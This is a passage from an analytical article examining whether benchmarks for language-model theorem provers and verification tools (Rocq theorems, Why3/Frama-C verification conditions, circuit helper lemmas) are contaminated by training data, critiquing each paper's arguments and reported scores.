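*Cobblestone* (2024), which presents another Rocq prover, relies on dates in the same way. Some of its test theorems come from three projects whose first commits are later than GPT-4's stated cutoff, including PnVRocqLib. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same PnVRocqLib theorems to test its coding agent, also called RAIN, which is built on DeepSeek-v4-flash. The agent proved 93 of the 97 theorems it could load. However, PnVRocqLib had been public since at least 2024 and the model was released in April 2026, so the dates no longer rule out recall.

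Zhou and colleagues therefore added a newer project, Parcas, whose developers first uploaded it on May 29, 2026, five weeks after the model's release. A release date is a safer boundary than a stated training cutoff, because a company cannot have trained the released version on anything later. They drew 100 theorems at random from Parcas and 100 from CoqStoq, and ran RAIN and two general-purpose coding agents ten times on each.

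| Agent, using DeepSeek-v4-flash | CoqStoq, pass@10 | CoqStoq, all attempts | Parcas, pass@10 | Parcas, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | 94% | 89.8% | 98% | 93.3% |
| Claude Code | 93% | 85.7% | 94% | 88.4% |
| OpenCode | 91% | 86.3% | 98% | 90.1% |

Every score was higher on Parcas than on CoqStoq, but if the CoqStoq scores had come mostly from recall, they should have collapsed on Parcas. Contamination is therefore not needed to explain the high CoqStoq scores. The test cannot show whether contamination added a few points, because Parcas may be easier, and RAIN could read the source code of outside libraries in the Parcas test, which it could not do in most of the other experiments. With 100 theorems in each sample, chance could also produce a difference of 4 points. Running Tactician on both samples would have given a rough control for difficulty, as it did for Rango.

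### Hidden names and goals cut from the middle of a proof

In *RocqStar*, Kozyrev, Khramov and colleagues (2026) test on 300 theorems from IMM, a project about the order in which processors carry out reads and writes to memory. They acknowledge that the IMM proofs have been public for some time, so they could not use publication dates to argue that the models had not seen them in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 51% of the theorems within 12 attempts, and their own agent, which plans a proof before writing it, proved 60%. Kozyrev and colleagues give three reasons to trust such scores.

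The first reason is that the model receives neither the theorem's name nor its original wording. It sees the goal as a proof state, with the variables and assumptions listed separately from the conclusion. This does little to hide where the theorem comes from. One IMM lemma states that `IPROP G'` is a subset of `IPROP G`, and its proof state still contains the unusual name `IPROP`, which identifies the project about as clearly as the lemma's own name would. The agent also has a tool that lists the theorem names in the file, including the target's. Kozyrev and colleagues did not compare scores with and without this change in presentation, so the reason is untested, and it is not very plausible.

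The second reason is that the score depends on how the system chooses the seven proved theorems from the same file that it includes in the prompt. For theorems with human proofs of five to eight tactics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 28% when the system chose theorems with similar wording and 36% when it chose those likely to have similar proofs. A model that had memorized every proof would not need better examples. But the result does not show how much of the 28% was recall. It also does not prove that the extra 8 points came from reasoning, because related proofs from the same file could also prompt a model to continue text it has memorized.

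The third is a proposal, for which they report no scores. Their tool BigRocq replays a human proof, stops after k steps, and turns the remaining goal into a new theorem. The following example is modeled on theirs, with k = 2:

```coq
Lemma eq_chain : forall a b c : nat, a = b -> b = c -> a = c.
Proof.
  intros a b c H1 H2.
  rewrite H1.
  rewrite H2.
  reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Lemma eq_chain_cut (a b c : nat) (H1 : a = b) (H2 : b = c) : b = c.
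Proof.
  rewrite H2.
  reflexivity.
Qed.
```

Kozyrev and colleagues argue that a larger k makes leakage less likely because the new goal looks less like the original theorem. However, the new proof is the end of the old one, word for word, so a model that has memorized the whole proof can reproduce its last two lines. The new goal is also easier. In this case, `exact H2` proves it in one step because the goal is now one of the assumptions.

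The easier goals could still make a useful test. Unlike most rewritten problems, they are no harder than the originals, so a model that proves the original theorem but fails on the cut version has probably relied on recognizing the statement. A higher score on the cut versions would be uninformative, because easier goals would raise scores anyway.

### Verification conditions that nobody stored

Software can also be proved correct by starting from ordinary program code with annotations. A tool turns the annotated program into *verification conditions*, logical formulas that together imply that the program is correct, and passes them to automated provers. Suppose a loop adds the numbers from 1 to n, and the programmer has noted that 2s = i(i + 1) holds after i rounds, where s is the running total. One verification condition, much shorter than real ones, is that if 2s = i(i + 1), then 2(s +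 i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2).

In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 600 verification conditions using two industrial tools, Why3 and the C program checker Frama-C. Half come from small programs that pose well-known difficulties, and half from C code such as the Linux kernel's scheduler. They translated these formulas into Lean, Rocq and Isabelle with about 800 hand-written rules per language.

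The programs are public and already verified, so automated provers could handle most of the original verification conditions. To make them harder, Xu and colleagues deleted the annotations that only help the prover, such as intermediate claims and auxiliary lemmas. On Why3's own examples, this cut the success rate of Why3's strongest automatic strategy from about 99% to about 62%. They then chose mostly hard conditions, and the same strategy proves 22% of the final benchmark.

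Xu and colleagues consider the risk of contamination extremely low for three reasons. Verification tools generate the conditions when needed and normally discard them. Existing provers fail on most of the harder versions, so no proofs of those can have existed. Why3 records only which prover succeeded, not the proof it found. They also looked for leaked proof details and found none.

These arguments are convincing for finished proofs, but they do not apply to the deleted annotations. In the summing example, the programmer might have added the intermediate claim that (i + 1)(i + 2) = i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1), which nearly completes the proof. The benchmark would omit this claim, but the public source file would still contain it, so a model trained on that file may have memorized the step that the benchmark requires it to find. Xu and colleagues could measure this by comparing scores on conditions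 that lost an annotation with scores on equally hard conditions that never had one.

The low scores are a firmer guarantee against large inflation from recall than any of the three reasons, because recall cannot have added more than 3 points to a score of 3%. With eight attempts per condition, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 3.0% in Lean and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which scores 88.1% on miniF2F, proved 2.2%. The best result for a language model was 11.5% in Isabelle, from a system that can call Sledgehammer, a tool that passes goals to automated provers. Sledgehammer alone proved 18%.

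This bound will loosen as scores rise. The first argument has already weakened. Xu and colleagues note that conditions can become permanent if someone deliberately publishes them, and their benchmark is now on GitHub.

### Helper lemmas that nobody published

Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026), in *Large Lemma Miners*, tested language models on a related task involving circuit designs. A tool tries to prove that a property of a circuit always holds by checking that it holds at the start and that each tick of the clock preserves it. Many true properties fail this check without a helper lemma, which the language model has to supply.

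One of their circuits is an arbiter, which decides which of two clients may use a shared resource. The property to prove is that if client 1 is waiting while client 0 has permission, client 1 gets permission at the next tick. The property is true, but the check fails because it also covers states the circuit can never reach. In one such state, both clients have permission and are still requesting it, so the circuit would take permission away from client 1 at the next tick. The lemma that both clients never have permission at once excludes such states.

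Peled and colleagues concede that some of their 109 tasks are old enough to be in the models' training data. They argue that, to their knowledge, nobody has published the helper lemmas, since most of the circuits come from collections made for other purposes. They base this on plausibility and did not search for the lemmas. A model may also not need a published lemma. The arbiter's purpose, for example, is to keep two clients from having permission at once, and a model can learn that from a textbook.

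Peled and colleagues worry more about the tasks they adapted from short C programs, because the loop invariants that answer the original problems may be online. Some of these tasks have names like `gulwani_fig1a`, which looks like a reference to a figure in a research paper that may well print the invariant. They argue that changing the language and structure reduces the risk.

Their prompt experiment measures how much it helps a model to have the answer available. Each prompt could include solved examples from a fixed pool, selected for their similarity to the task. Eighteen of the 109 tasks were also in that pool, so their prompts could contain the answer. The table averages the published scores of six models, which could revise their lemmas over several rounds.

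| Tasks | Number | No examples in the prompt | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool of examples | 18 | 79% | 95% |
| Other tasks from C programs, including variants of examples in the pool | 31 | 76% | 82% |
| All other circuits | 60 | 56% | 56% |

Including one example in the prompt raised the score by about 16 points on circuits where the example could be the answer itself, by 6 points on the group that includes close variants, and not at all on the other circuits. The 16 points are not an estimate of inflation from training data, because a model can copy text in its prompt much more easily than text that appeared once in its training data.

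Even without examples, the models scored 20 points higher on the C tasks than on the other circuits. Memorized loop invariants could explain this gap, but so could the simplicity of the short C programs. The models had no difficulty when Peled and colleagues renamed variables or changed parameters, but struggled when a variant needed an additional lemma, for example to rule out overflow. Both results are consistent with a model that remembers the standard invariant and with one that can derive it but finds the longer problem harder. A direct check would be to search the papers behind the C programs for printed invariants and score the tasks that have them separately.
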